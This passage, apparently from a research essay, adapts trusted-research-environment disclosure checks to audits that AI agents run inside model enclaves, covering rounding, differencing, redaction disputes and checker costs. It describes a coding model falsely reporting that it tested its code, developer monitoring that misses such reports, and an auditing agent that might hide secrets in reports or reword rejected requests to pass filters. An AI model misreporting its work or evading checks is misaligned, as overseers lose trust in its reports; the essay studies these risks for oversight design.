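Rounding still helps protect people. Ritchie warns that a precise statistic can reveal every answer behind it if there are few answers and each comes from a short scale. Suppose four users rate a model's advice from 1 to 5, with a mean of 4.75. The ratings must add up to 19, so three users gave it 5 and one gave it 4. If the agent rounds the mean to 5, the total could be 18, 19 or 20, and four different sets of ratings are possible. A threshold of ten would block this mean, but the example shows why an agent should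 not report more decimal places than it needs.

### Dominance with a single contributor

A dominance rule allows a total to be released only if the smaller contributions are large enough to hide the largest one. A figure that describes one developer has no smaller contributions, so it always fails. A checker who applied the rule would refuse to release the total computing power used to train one model, even if that figure was not secret.

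The rule could still help when an audit covers several companies. Suppose four developers report 40, 3, 2 and 1 security incidents, and the auditor has promised not to reveal how many each had. The published total is 46. The developer with three incidents can subtract its own and learn that the largest number is at most 43, which is only 7.5% too high. Under a 10% rule the total fails because

46 − 40 − 3 = 3,

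which is less than 10% of 40.

A dominance rule can show that the total breaks the auditor's promise to hide the 40. It doesn't establish that the auditor should have made that promise, or that the public would be worse off for knowing which company had most of the incidents.

Dominance may also matter in a developer's customer records. One business customer might account for most of a model's use in an industry, so even a total covering many customers could reveal that customer's activity. The ordinary dominance rule would work here because the customer is one of several contributors to the total.

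### Release only what the finding needs

TREs ask researchers to take out only the results they need. Ritchie gives two reasons: checkers' time is limited, and every unnecessary release increases the risk of secondary disclosure. Both apply to audits, whatever the secret is. To report that a model recommended bottled water in 31 of 50 replies, an agent needs to export the count, a description of the questions and perhaps a few replies, but not the model's internal measurements for every word.

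The limit should apply only to what leaves the enclave, so that a reviewer inside can still see material such as the replies the agent left out.

A developer could misuse this rule by calling any embarrassing evidence unnecessary. ISED's minimum list would help prevent that by requiring every released finding to include the method, the model version and the uncertainty, even if the claim made sense without them. For instance, 12 failures in 50 is a rate of 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%. A reader who sees only the 24% might wrongly conclude that this model is worse than another that scored 20%.

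The requirement to describe each file applies equally well to findings about a model. In Ritchie's decision tree, checkers first decide whether they know what they are looking at, and they should reject the output if the researcher has not given them enough information. An unlabelled file of 5,000 numbers from inside a model should stay in the enclave for the same reason. The agent should explain what the numbers measure, which version of the model produced them, and which earlier releases describe the same thing. The explanation should also stay inside until someone has checked it.

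### New types for audit outputs

SACRO designed its statbarns for statistics about people or firms, but the same method of sorting could work for audit outputs if someone defined new types. A possible set is:

| Type | Example | Main risk | Possible remedy | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate on the agent's own tests | Failed 12 of 50 prompts | Narrow categories hint at secret questions | Merge categories | Low |
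| Rate among real users | Gave 312 users a wrong dose | Small groups of people | Threshold and rounding | High |
| Excerpt | A reply that explains how to make a poison | Hazardous instructions, user data or secret questions | Cut, generalise or replace with a synthetic example | High |
| Internal measurement | A pattern was active in 41 of 50 conversations | Architecture or weights | Release a summary in fixed categories | High |
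| Narrative | The agent's account of why the model failed | Any protected item, mentioned in passing | Check each fact separately, then read the whole | High |

Rates need to be split into two types because Ritchie does not allow statistics that need little review in the same barn as statistics that need close review. With only one type, checkers would have to either study every harmless test score or approve figures about small groups of users with little review.

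Narrative fits the method least well, because it has no mathematical form and can contain any of the other types. An agent might write that a signal was strongest at layer 64, four fifths of the way through the model. A reader could divide 64 by 0.8 and learn that the model has 80 layers. Software could pull out the numbers and quotations for separate checks, but someone would still need to read the text for secrets expressed in words.

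### Who might work out the secret?

Ritchie recommends a "default-open" approach, in which checkers assume an output is safe unless they can describe a plausible chain of events that would lead to a disclosure. The alternative is to refuse release until someone has ruled out every risk. Ritchie objects that this invites endless "what if?" questions, because nobody can prove a disclosure will never happen.

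A default-open approach would be valuable in an audit, where a developer might object that almost any result could help its competitors. The developer would have to explain how a competitor could work out a particular secret from a published failure rate. If it could not describe the steps, the checker would release the figure.

However, the approach is safer for statistics than for models. The Government Analysis Function asks its statisticians to imagine intruders such as a journalist looking for a story or a friend who happens to recognise someone in a table. Tlaie and Farrell consider a wider range of attackers on AI evaluations, from amateur hackers to state espionage programmes, including well-resourced attackers who query a model to reconstruct its architecture or training data. A rival AI company might routinely do calculations that a patient's neighbour would never attempt.

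It would therefore make sense to release rates on the agent's own tests by default, but to require positive evidence of safety before releasing detailed internal measurements. The stricter rule suits internal measurements because a developer cannot recall weights or a design secret once a competitor has them, whereas a mistaken refusal can be corrected later.

### How two harmless figures reveal 80 layers

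Secondary disclosure remains a risk even when there is only one model and nobody to pick out from a group. In an invented case, an agent measures how strongly each layer responds to attempts at deception. In March it exports the mean score, 0.42 per layer. In April, for a different finding, it exports the total score across all layers, 33.6. Anyone who has both can calculate

33.6 ÷ 0.42 = 80.

The model has 80 layers, which can't be worked out from the mean score or the total score alone. A model of any depth could have the same mean, and the same total could come from many layers with low scores or a few with high ones.

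If the agent has rounded both figures, the number of layers is slightly less certain. The true mean could be anywhere from 0.415 to 0.425 and the true total from 33.55 to 33.65, so there could be 79, 80 or 81 layers, which is still a very good estimate. Rounding the total to the nearest ten would give better protection, since a published total of 30 would be consistent with 59 to 84 layers.

The existing statbarns would not flag this pair. Ritchie puts means and totals in the same barn because researchers normally publish the sample size, so a reader can convert one into the other. This is a reasonable simplification for a table of patients, but in the layer example the sample size is the secret, and the habit of publishing it alongside the mean would disclose it.

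The agent could have avoided the problem by reporting less. If it found that later layers responded more strongly than earlier ones, it could have compared the average for the last third of the model with the average for the first third. Government statisticians take a similar precaution when they publish every table for the same geographical areas. If every internal measurement in an audit used the same thirds, readers could not combine different groupings to work out the number of layers. But they also could not see an effect confined to one or two layers, so for some findings the precaution would hide too much.

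### A record of every release

The checker has to know about the March mean to catch the April total. Ritchie advises that checkers should generally not look at earlier releases unless they suspect that someone has released nearly identical outputs. That exception would not help with the layers, because the two figures look different and come from separate findings.

A model enclave therefore needs a record of everything that has left it, including releases to other auditors. The record should also include what the developer has published, since an outsider can combine a released mean with a total from the developer's technical report. Statistics has modest precedents. Diack, in a master's dissertation, credits a colleague at National Records of Scotland with introducing a spreadsheet for tracking differencing, which became key to developing an R package. Tlaie and Farrell propose tamper-proof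 logs of who accessed a model, which computations they ran and when they produced results. A checker would also need the released figures and a description of how each was calculated.

When findings are numbers, software could do part of the search. The developer would list its protected quantities, such as the number of layers, and the record would store the formula behind every released figure. Before the April total was released, the software would test whether that total and the earlier figures together determined any protected quantity. The complete record would have to stay in the enclave, because it would show an attacker which figures to combine and so would be almost as sensitive as the secrets.

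An agent makes it harder to find combinations of outputs that disclose something, because it can run so many queries. The Government Analysis Function warns that disclosure becomes more likely when there are enough statistics about the same population. In a TRE, a table about schools and another about cancer may have no people in common, so the checker can ignore the pair. But everything an agent exports from an enclave describes the same model, so if 200 figures are released, any of the 19,900 pairs might reveal something about the model's design.

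The agent also chooses its tests using results that outsiders have not seen, so a list of the tests can disclose information even if the results are withheld. For example, if the last file in a series is called "layer_80", the name alone suggests how many layers the model has.

Ritchie describes two arrangements with researchers that could be adapted for agents. One researcher needed a large number of tables, so the checkers raised the threshold from 10 to 20 and checked the program that produced the tables instead of each table. Another wanted a single very large table and had only two chances to submit an acceptable version. An enclave could likewise approve a strict reporting template in advance, let the agent run any number of tests, and release one set of results at the end. The checker would still need to compare that set with earlier audits, but the agent could not reveal a secret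 through a long series of small exports.

### Differential privacy and facts about the whole model

Could differential privacy replace some of this searching? Its calibrated noise puts an exact limit on the effect of any one person's record. For any possible published result,

probability with the record ≤ *e*^ε × probability without it.

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, including one person's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. If each user can add at most one to a count, the usual method adds noise with an average size of one. A count of 312 users who received a wrong dose might appear as 311 or 314, which makes no practical difference to the finding. If the count were of conversations instead, and one user could have written 40, the noise would have to be 40 times larger to give the same protection.

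The method is particularly useful against differencing, because its guarantee holds even if the reader has other information about the users. But each additional question weakens the guarantee or requires more noise. By the simplest accounting, the values of ε for separate releases add up. If an agent requested 200 counts about the same users with a total ε of 1, each count would get an ε of only 0.005. The average noise would rise to 200 users per count, so the released version of a true count of 312 would be almost useless. More refined accounting can reduce the noise, but the enclave would still have to limit how many questions the agent could ask about user records.

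The number of layers is different because it stays at 80 whether or not the data include any particular person. Noise designed to hide one person's contribution might change the total score from 33.6 to 33.7, but dividing by 0.42 would still give about 80. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) makes the general point that an analysis can leak trade secrets through the overall properties of a dataset, even with differential privacy.

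Tlaie and Farrell recommend differential privacy for evaluation results partly because outsiders might use the results to infer a model's structure or training examples. Differential privacy is poorly suited to hiding a model's structure. It is better suited to protecting training examples, but even then the noise is hard to calibrate. Enclave staff know how much one user can change a count in a log, but nobody can easily calculate how much one training example changed a model's behaviour.

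Some researchers have designed noise to hide properties of a whole dataset. Chen (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, tested methods that made such properties harder to infer while keeping the results much more useful than a crude extension of differential privacy did. But *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) cautions that these approaches may need a lot of noise and that it is unclear which alternatives readers should be unable to tell apart.

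Both problems would arise with the layers. Suppose the developer wanted to prevent readers from telling whether a model had 60 layers or 100. At a mean score of 0.42 per layer, the total would be 25.2 for the smaller model and 42 for the larger. The noise would have to mask a difference of 16.8, which is half the true total. Leaving out the total would be simpler and would not weaken the March finding.

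The enclave also could not apply such noise to every fact about the model as a whole, because the failure rate is one of those facts. If a model deceives users in 30% of tests, noise that made this rate indistinguishable from 5% would protect the developer by hiding the finding that the auditor was there to report.

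## Who checks an audit finding and who can refuse it

A developer that could obscure its model's failure rate with noise, or delete it, would have an obvious motive to do so. The fairness of any release rule therefore depends on who applies it. In a TRE, the checker mostly guards data about somebody else. An ONS checker who clears a table about pupils changing school has no stake in whether the results are encouraging or alarming.

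| Case | Who investigates | Who checks the release | Checker's stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRS | Accredited researcher | ONS staff, and the data owner for some exceptions | Little for ONS staff, sometimes more for a department |
| OpenSAFELY | Accredited researcher | Two trained checkers, then NHS England before publication | Little for the checkers, some for NHS England |
| METR's work at AI companies | METR's staff | Usually the developer | High |
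| Auditing agent in an enclave | The agent and the organisation that runs it | Not settled | Depends on the choice |

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audit Cards* that AI developers have a vested interest in favourable audit results. A developer could mislead the public by blocking unfavourable findings more often than favourable ones, even if it altered none of them. Suppose an agent produces 100 findings, half of them favourable and all equally safe to release. If the developer blocks 10% of the favourable findings and 40% of the unfavourable ones, the public sees 45 favourable findings and 30 unfavourable ones, so 60% of the published findings are favourable instead of 50%.

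Unfortunately, the developer is also the best judge of what is secret. An outsider may not realise that a passing remark about memory use reveals a model's design, but an engineer who built the model would notice at once.

### Four ways to divide the decision

| Arrangement | Cost | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer redacts and the auditor comments | Low, because the developer already knows the secrets | The developer removes embarrassing findings as commercially sensitive |
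| A neutral checker decides | Moderate, because an outsider has to learn what is secret | The checker misses a secret or refuses too much |
| The developer and the auditor each name a checker | High, because two people read everything and may disagree | One side blocks whatever it dislikes |
| A filter agreed in advance decides | High at first, then very low | A secret that nobody anticipated gets through |

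METR has mostly worked under the first arrangement. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for this work. The developer would have a limited time to correct errors and request redactions. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions.

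Charnock and colleagues liken these limits to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He would let a developer remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The weak point is the exception for commercially sensitive information. A bad safety result can drive away customers, so a developer could remove it as commercially sensitive without admitting that it objected to the result being unfavourable.

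An auditor could treat an unexplained redaction as a bad sign. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The paper proposes that independent auditors examine AI companies using non-public information, and it defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited check of one system to continuous monitoring that could detect deliberate deception.

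Brundage and colleagues would send disagreements about redaction to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists. An arbitrator would have less to read than a neutral checker who reviews every request, but would see only the redactions that an auditor contests. METR has admitted to setting a high bar for contesting them.

A neutral checker would need to see the developer's secrets, so the developer would have to trust one more organisation with them. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers. Members of these teams can read confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. The checker would also be hardly neutral if it depended on one developer's fees. Other professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues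 doubt that AI auditors could stay below those limits with so few large developers to serve.

Governments could help decide who qualifies to check findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law of September 2026 that lets a state agency designate expert bodies to evaluate AI systems. Such a body could be a neutral checker for audits it had not conducted. The California law doesn't require developers to use one, but Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

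The European Union has given a public authority more direct power. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can fine a provider that does not comply. When it demands access, it specifies the technical means, conditions and time limit. The detailed regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026. It covers how experts are selected, written observations on preliminary findings and how confidential information is protected, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These rules govern the Commission's own evaluations, so a private auditor could not use them to overrule a developer.

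Under the third arrangement, the developer's checker would probably be better at spotting secrets, and the auditor's at spotting weak reasons for withholding a finding. OpenSAFELY's two checkers discuss a file until they agree, but unlike the developer and the auditor, they have no reason to want opposite outcomes. If both sides of an audit had to approve every release, the developer would have a veto, and if either could approve alone, the auditor could release anything, so a third person would have to settle disagreements. If the checkers disagreed about 100 requests in 1,000 and the third person spent half an hour on each disagreement, that would add 50 hours of work.

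A filter agreed in advance stops the developer from changing the rules after it sees a bad result. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for auditors, who could register their questions, measures and success criteria before they start. But nobody can list every way of expressing a secret, and an agent could reword a rejected request until it passed. The developer might also bargain for a filter so strict that it blocked most criticism.

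A combination of the four seems better than any one alone. The filter could release routine tables, a checker from each side could read everything else, and a neutral checker could settle disputes.

### Who answers for an agent's requests

TREs rely on "safe people" as well as output checks. Researchers must pass an assessment and can face penalties for a breach. HDR UK, the national institute for health data, expects TREs to record what users access and to be able to bar those who break the rules, subject to appeal.

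An agent might pass the same assessment, but this would be weak evidence of how it will behave later, because its operator could change its instructions or replace the underlying model. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should reassess a language model whenever its developer deploys an updated version, and the same reasoning applies to a model that conducts audits. Punishment would also have less effect, because an agent has no career to lose and its operator can start another copy under a different name if the enclave bars it.

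SATRE, a specification for organisations that run TREs, has account rules that assume a human user. Each account must belong to one person, and the operator must be reasonably convinced of that person's identity. If an auditing organisation ran 200 copies of an agent under one account, the log would not show which copy had opened a file. The enclave could give each copy its own identifier and record its model version and instructions. That would help staff trace a leak, but they would still need a person to hold responsible.

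A named organisation should therefore answer for everything its agent requests. Brundage and colleagues likewise make a lead auditor who hires subcontractors responsible for the scope, assessments, conclusions and reporting of the whole audit. Auditors who mishandled secrets could face contractual liability and professional sanctions. Similarly, the SRS requires supervisors of researchers with provisional accreditation to accept responsibility for any breach. SATRE allows only data owners and the individual users they authorise to take data out. Under such a rule, an agent could draft an export request, but an authorised employee would have to submit it.

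The employee's signature could become a formality. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. They also warn that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. Someone who signs hundreds of an agent's requests each month may not have read them. The organisation should therefore have something to lose, such as a deposit or its access to the enclave.

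Penalties would make people supervise the agent more carefully, but they might not stop an agent from deliberately hiding secrets in its reports. Checkers should not assume an agent is honest the way they assume a researcher is.

### Checking secrecy and checking truth

Whether a finding is safe to release is a separate question from whether it is true. The disclosure checker decides whether readers could learn a protected item from the finding. Someone else needs to decide whether the evidence supports it. TREs mostly leave that decision to the researcher, but when an agent has done the work, perhaps nobody understands the analysis.

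The organisation that runs the agent should check the finding first, using staff who took no part in the investigation. Staufer and colleagues suggest that an evaluator's own experts can review a report in this way. For an important finding, a second organisation could repeat the work inside the enclave. Brundage and colleagues want the unredacted report to contain enough detail for another auditor with the same access to reproduce the key steps. ISED also advises evaluators to enable replication where feasible.

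The developer can help check a finding because it may know, for example, that a strange result came from a broken test. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions, with its responses on record. But it should not be able to block a release by claiming the finding is wrong, just as a government department should not be able to refuse a TRE output for poor quality.

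Published evaluations often include little about the evaluators' access, resources, selection or funding. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they explained different parts of the evaluation process. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which includes who chose and paid them. The scores don't measure the quality of the evaluations.

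### Recorded decisions and appeals

Operators who follow SATRE must have a documented process for disclosure control, apply it to every output and make someone responsible for checking. They also need a written policy for outputs that nobody can check by hand, such as the weights of a trained model.

Two of the provisions most useful for audits are optional: approval by someone independent of the project, and a machine-readable record of the thresholds, settings and software versions used to check each release. An earlier version of SATRE explains that many TREs would benefit from an optional provision but that an operator may have reasons to leave it out.

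SATRE's *Output Management* describes an auditable record of what left the environment, when, and under whose authority. An audit would also need a record of refusals, because a developer's influence is most visible in the findings that are not released. None of SATRE's nine provisions on output management mentions an appeal.

HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs* is stricter. It requires TREs to make consistent and timely decisions, record how they reached them, publish their criteria and offer an appeals process. The requirements do not specify who should hear an appeal or how long it may take.

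Both the auditor and the developer would need a right of appeal. The auditor could appeal after a refusal, but the developer would have to appeal before a release. A developer could exploit this to delay releases by appealing against every one. One remedy would be to set deadlines, such as five working days for the developer to object and ten for the neutral checker to decide. If the neutral checker made the original decision, somebody else should hear the appeal.

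A developer that can read the agent's activity log may also learn of a finding before anyone submits it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in its comments on the draft European regulation, discussed a provision that would let the Commission make a developer disable logging of the Commission's evaluations. An enclave still needs a log to investigate leaks, so the neutral checker could keep it instead of the developer.

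Sometimes a checker will be right to withhold a finding that needs urgent action. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety. If the response is inadequate, the evaluator could go to the board or another oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to the government. This would let someone with authority act on the finding without publishing the dangerous details.

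### Grading one export request

Suppose an agent gives an unreleased coding model 2,000 tasks and compares the model's report on each task with a log of what it did. In 37 runs, the model falsely reported that it had tested its code. The agent asks to release a table of the results, six transcript excerpts, a plot of measurements from inside the model and a two-page narrative. Using OpenSAFELY's three grades, the checkers might decide as follows:

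| Item | Grade | Reason | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of false reports by type of task | Approve | It covers only the agent's own tests and reveals nothing about people or the model's design | None needed |
| Four excerpts | Approve | They contain no protected items | None needed |
| Fifth excerpt | Approve subject to change | It quotes a secret test question | A note that a description replaces the question |
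| Sixth excerpt | Reject for public release | It contains working instructions for a cyberattack | A note that the checkers withheld one excerpt as hazardous, and who has received it |
| Plot | Approve subject to change | It has one point for each layer of the model | A note that the plot shows less detail to protect the architecture |
| Narrative | Approve subject to change | It describes a secret training method and a gap in the developer's monitoring | A mark at each change, with a review date for the monitoring gap |

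The table would be safe to release even if one type of task had only four false reports, because it counts model runs rather than people. The table should identify the model version and give the uncertainty. The overall rate is 1.85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 2.5%.

To hide the number of layers, the agent could plot one average for each third of the model. Removing the labels from the original plot would not hide the number, because readers could count the points. Someone who has seen the original should confirm that the simpler plot still supports the claim.

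The checkers disagree only about the narrative. The agent writes that the developer's monitoring software missed 30 of the 37 false reports, and explains what those 30 had in common. The developer wants to delete both statements as commercially sensitive, and the auditor's checker objects. The neutral checker keeps the number, which would not help anyone evade the software. The explanation might, so the checker withholds it until the developer has fixed the fault. Free text can also contain more information than is apparent, so the narrative should be no longer than the finding requires.

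A notice at the top of the published finding would list every change: one excerpt withheld, one excerpt edited, one plot simplified and two passages of the narrative altered. It would also record whether any of them affected the conclusion. This would give readers more information than METR's redaction summary statement, which covers only the redactions METR considers important. The checkers should choose the reason for each change from a fixed list, because a specific explanation could itself be dangerous. For instance, a note that an excerpt explained how to attack a water company would show attackers what the model can do.

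Checking whether the finding is true would take much longer. A second investigator should confirm the 37 false reports, then look for others that the agent missed in the remaining 1,963 runs. If she read a random 100 of those and found none, she could be about 95% confident that the agent missed fewer than 3%, or about 59, so the true total could still be as high as 96. If she read 300 and found none, the limit would fall to 1%, or about 20 missed reports, but the reading would take 50 hours at ten minutes per run. She should also find out how the agent chose the six excerpts, because readers who see only the six most shocking cases could mistake carelessness for deliberate deception.

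### How many checkers an enclave would need

Suppose an enclave receives 1,000 export requests a month and two people spend ten minutes each on every one. The disclosure check alone would take

1,000 × 2 × 10 = 20,000 minutes,

or about 333 hours. If a full-time checker can spend 120 hours a month reading requests, the enclave would need three checkers.

Ten minutes may be enough to check a few tables, since more than half of the OpenSAFELY reviews that staff timed took less than that. The request about false reports would take 35 minutes if a checker spent two minutes on the table, three on each excerpt, five on the plot and ten on the narrative. If two people read each of 1,000 such requests a month, the checking would take about 1,167 hours, which is the work of ten people.

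At an assumed $100 an hour, the lower estimate comes to about $400,000 a year and the higher one to $1.4 million. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Checking every request twice could therefore cost as much as a basic audit, but would be easier to afford as part of a continuous one.

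Software could clear the table if the agent used a fixed template with no free-text labels and every count came from its own tests. It could also clear a plot of the three averages if the parties had already approved that format. It could search the excerpts for names and known test questions, but a person would still have to read the excerpts and the narrative.

Letting software alone clear even a table would depart from TRE practice. SATRE's guidance is that fully automated checking is unlikely to be appropriate, and the organisations that adopted SACRO's consensus statement agreed that a person should check every output. The case for an exception is that these tables contain no personal data. If 400 of the 1,000 requests contained only such tables, and both checkers spent ten minutes on each of the other 600, they would need 200 hours in total. Checking a random 5% of the 400 to test the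 software would add about seven hours.

The enclave can also partly control how many requests it receives. An agent can write another request with almost no effort, but each one takes up people's time. The enclave could set a monthly limit or charge the responsible organisation for every request. Either would give the organisation's staff a reason to decide which findings are worth releasing.
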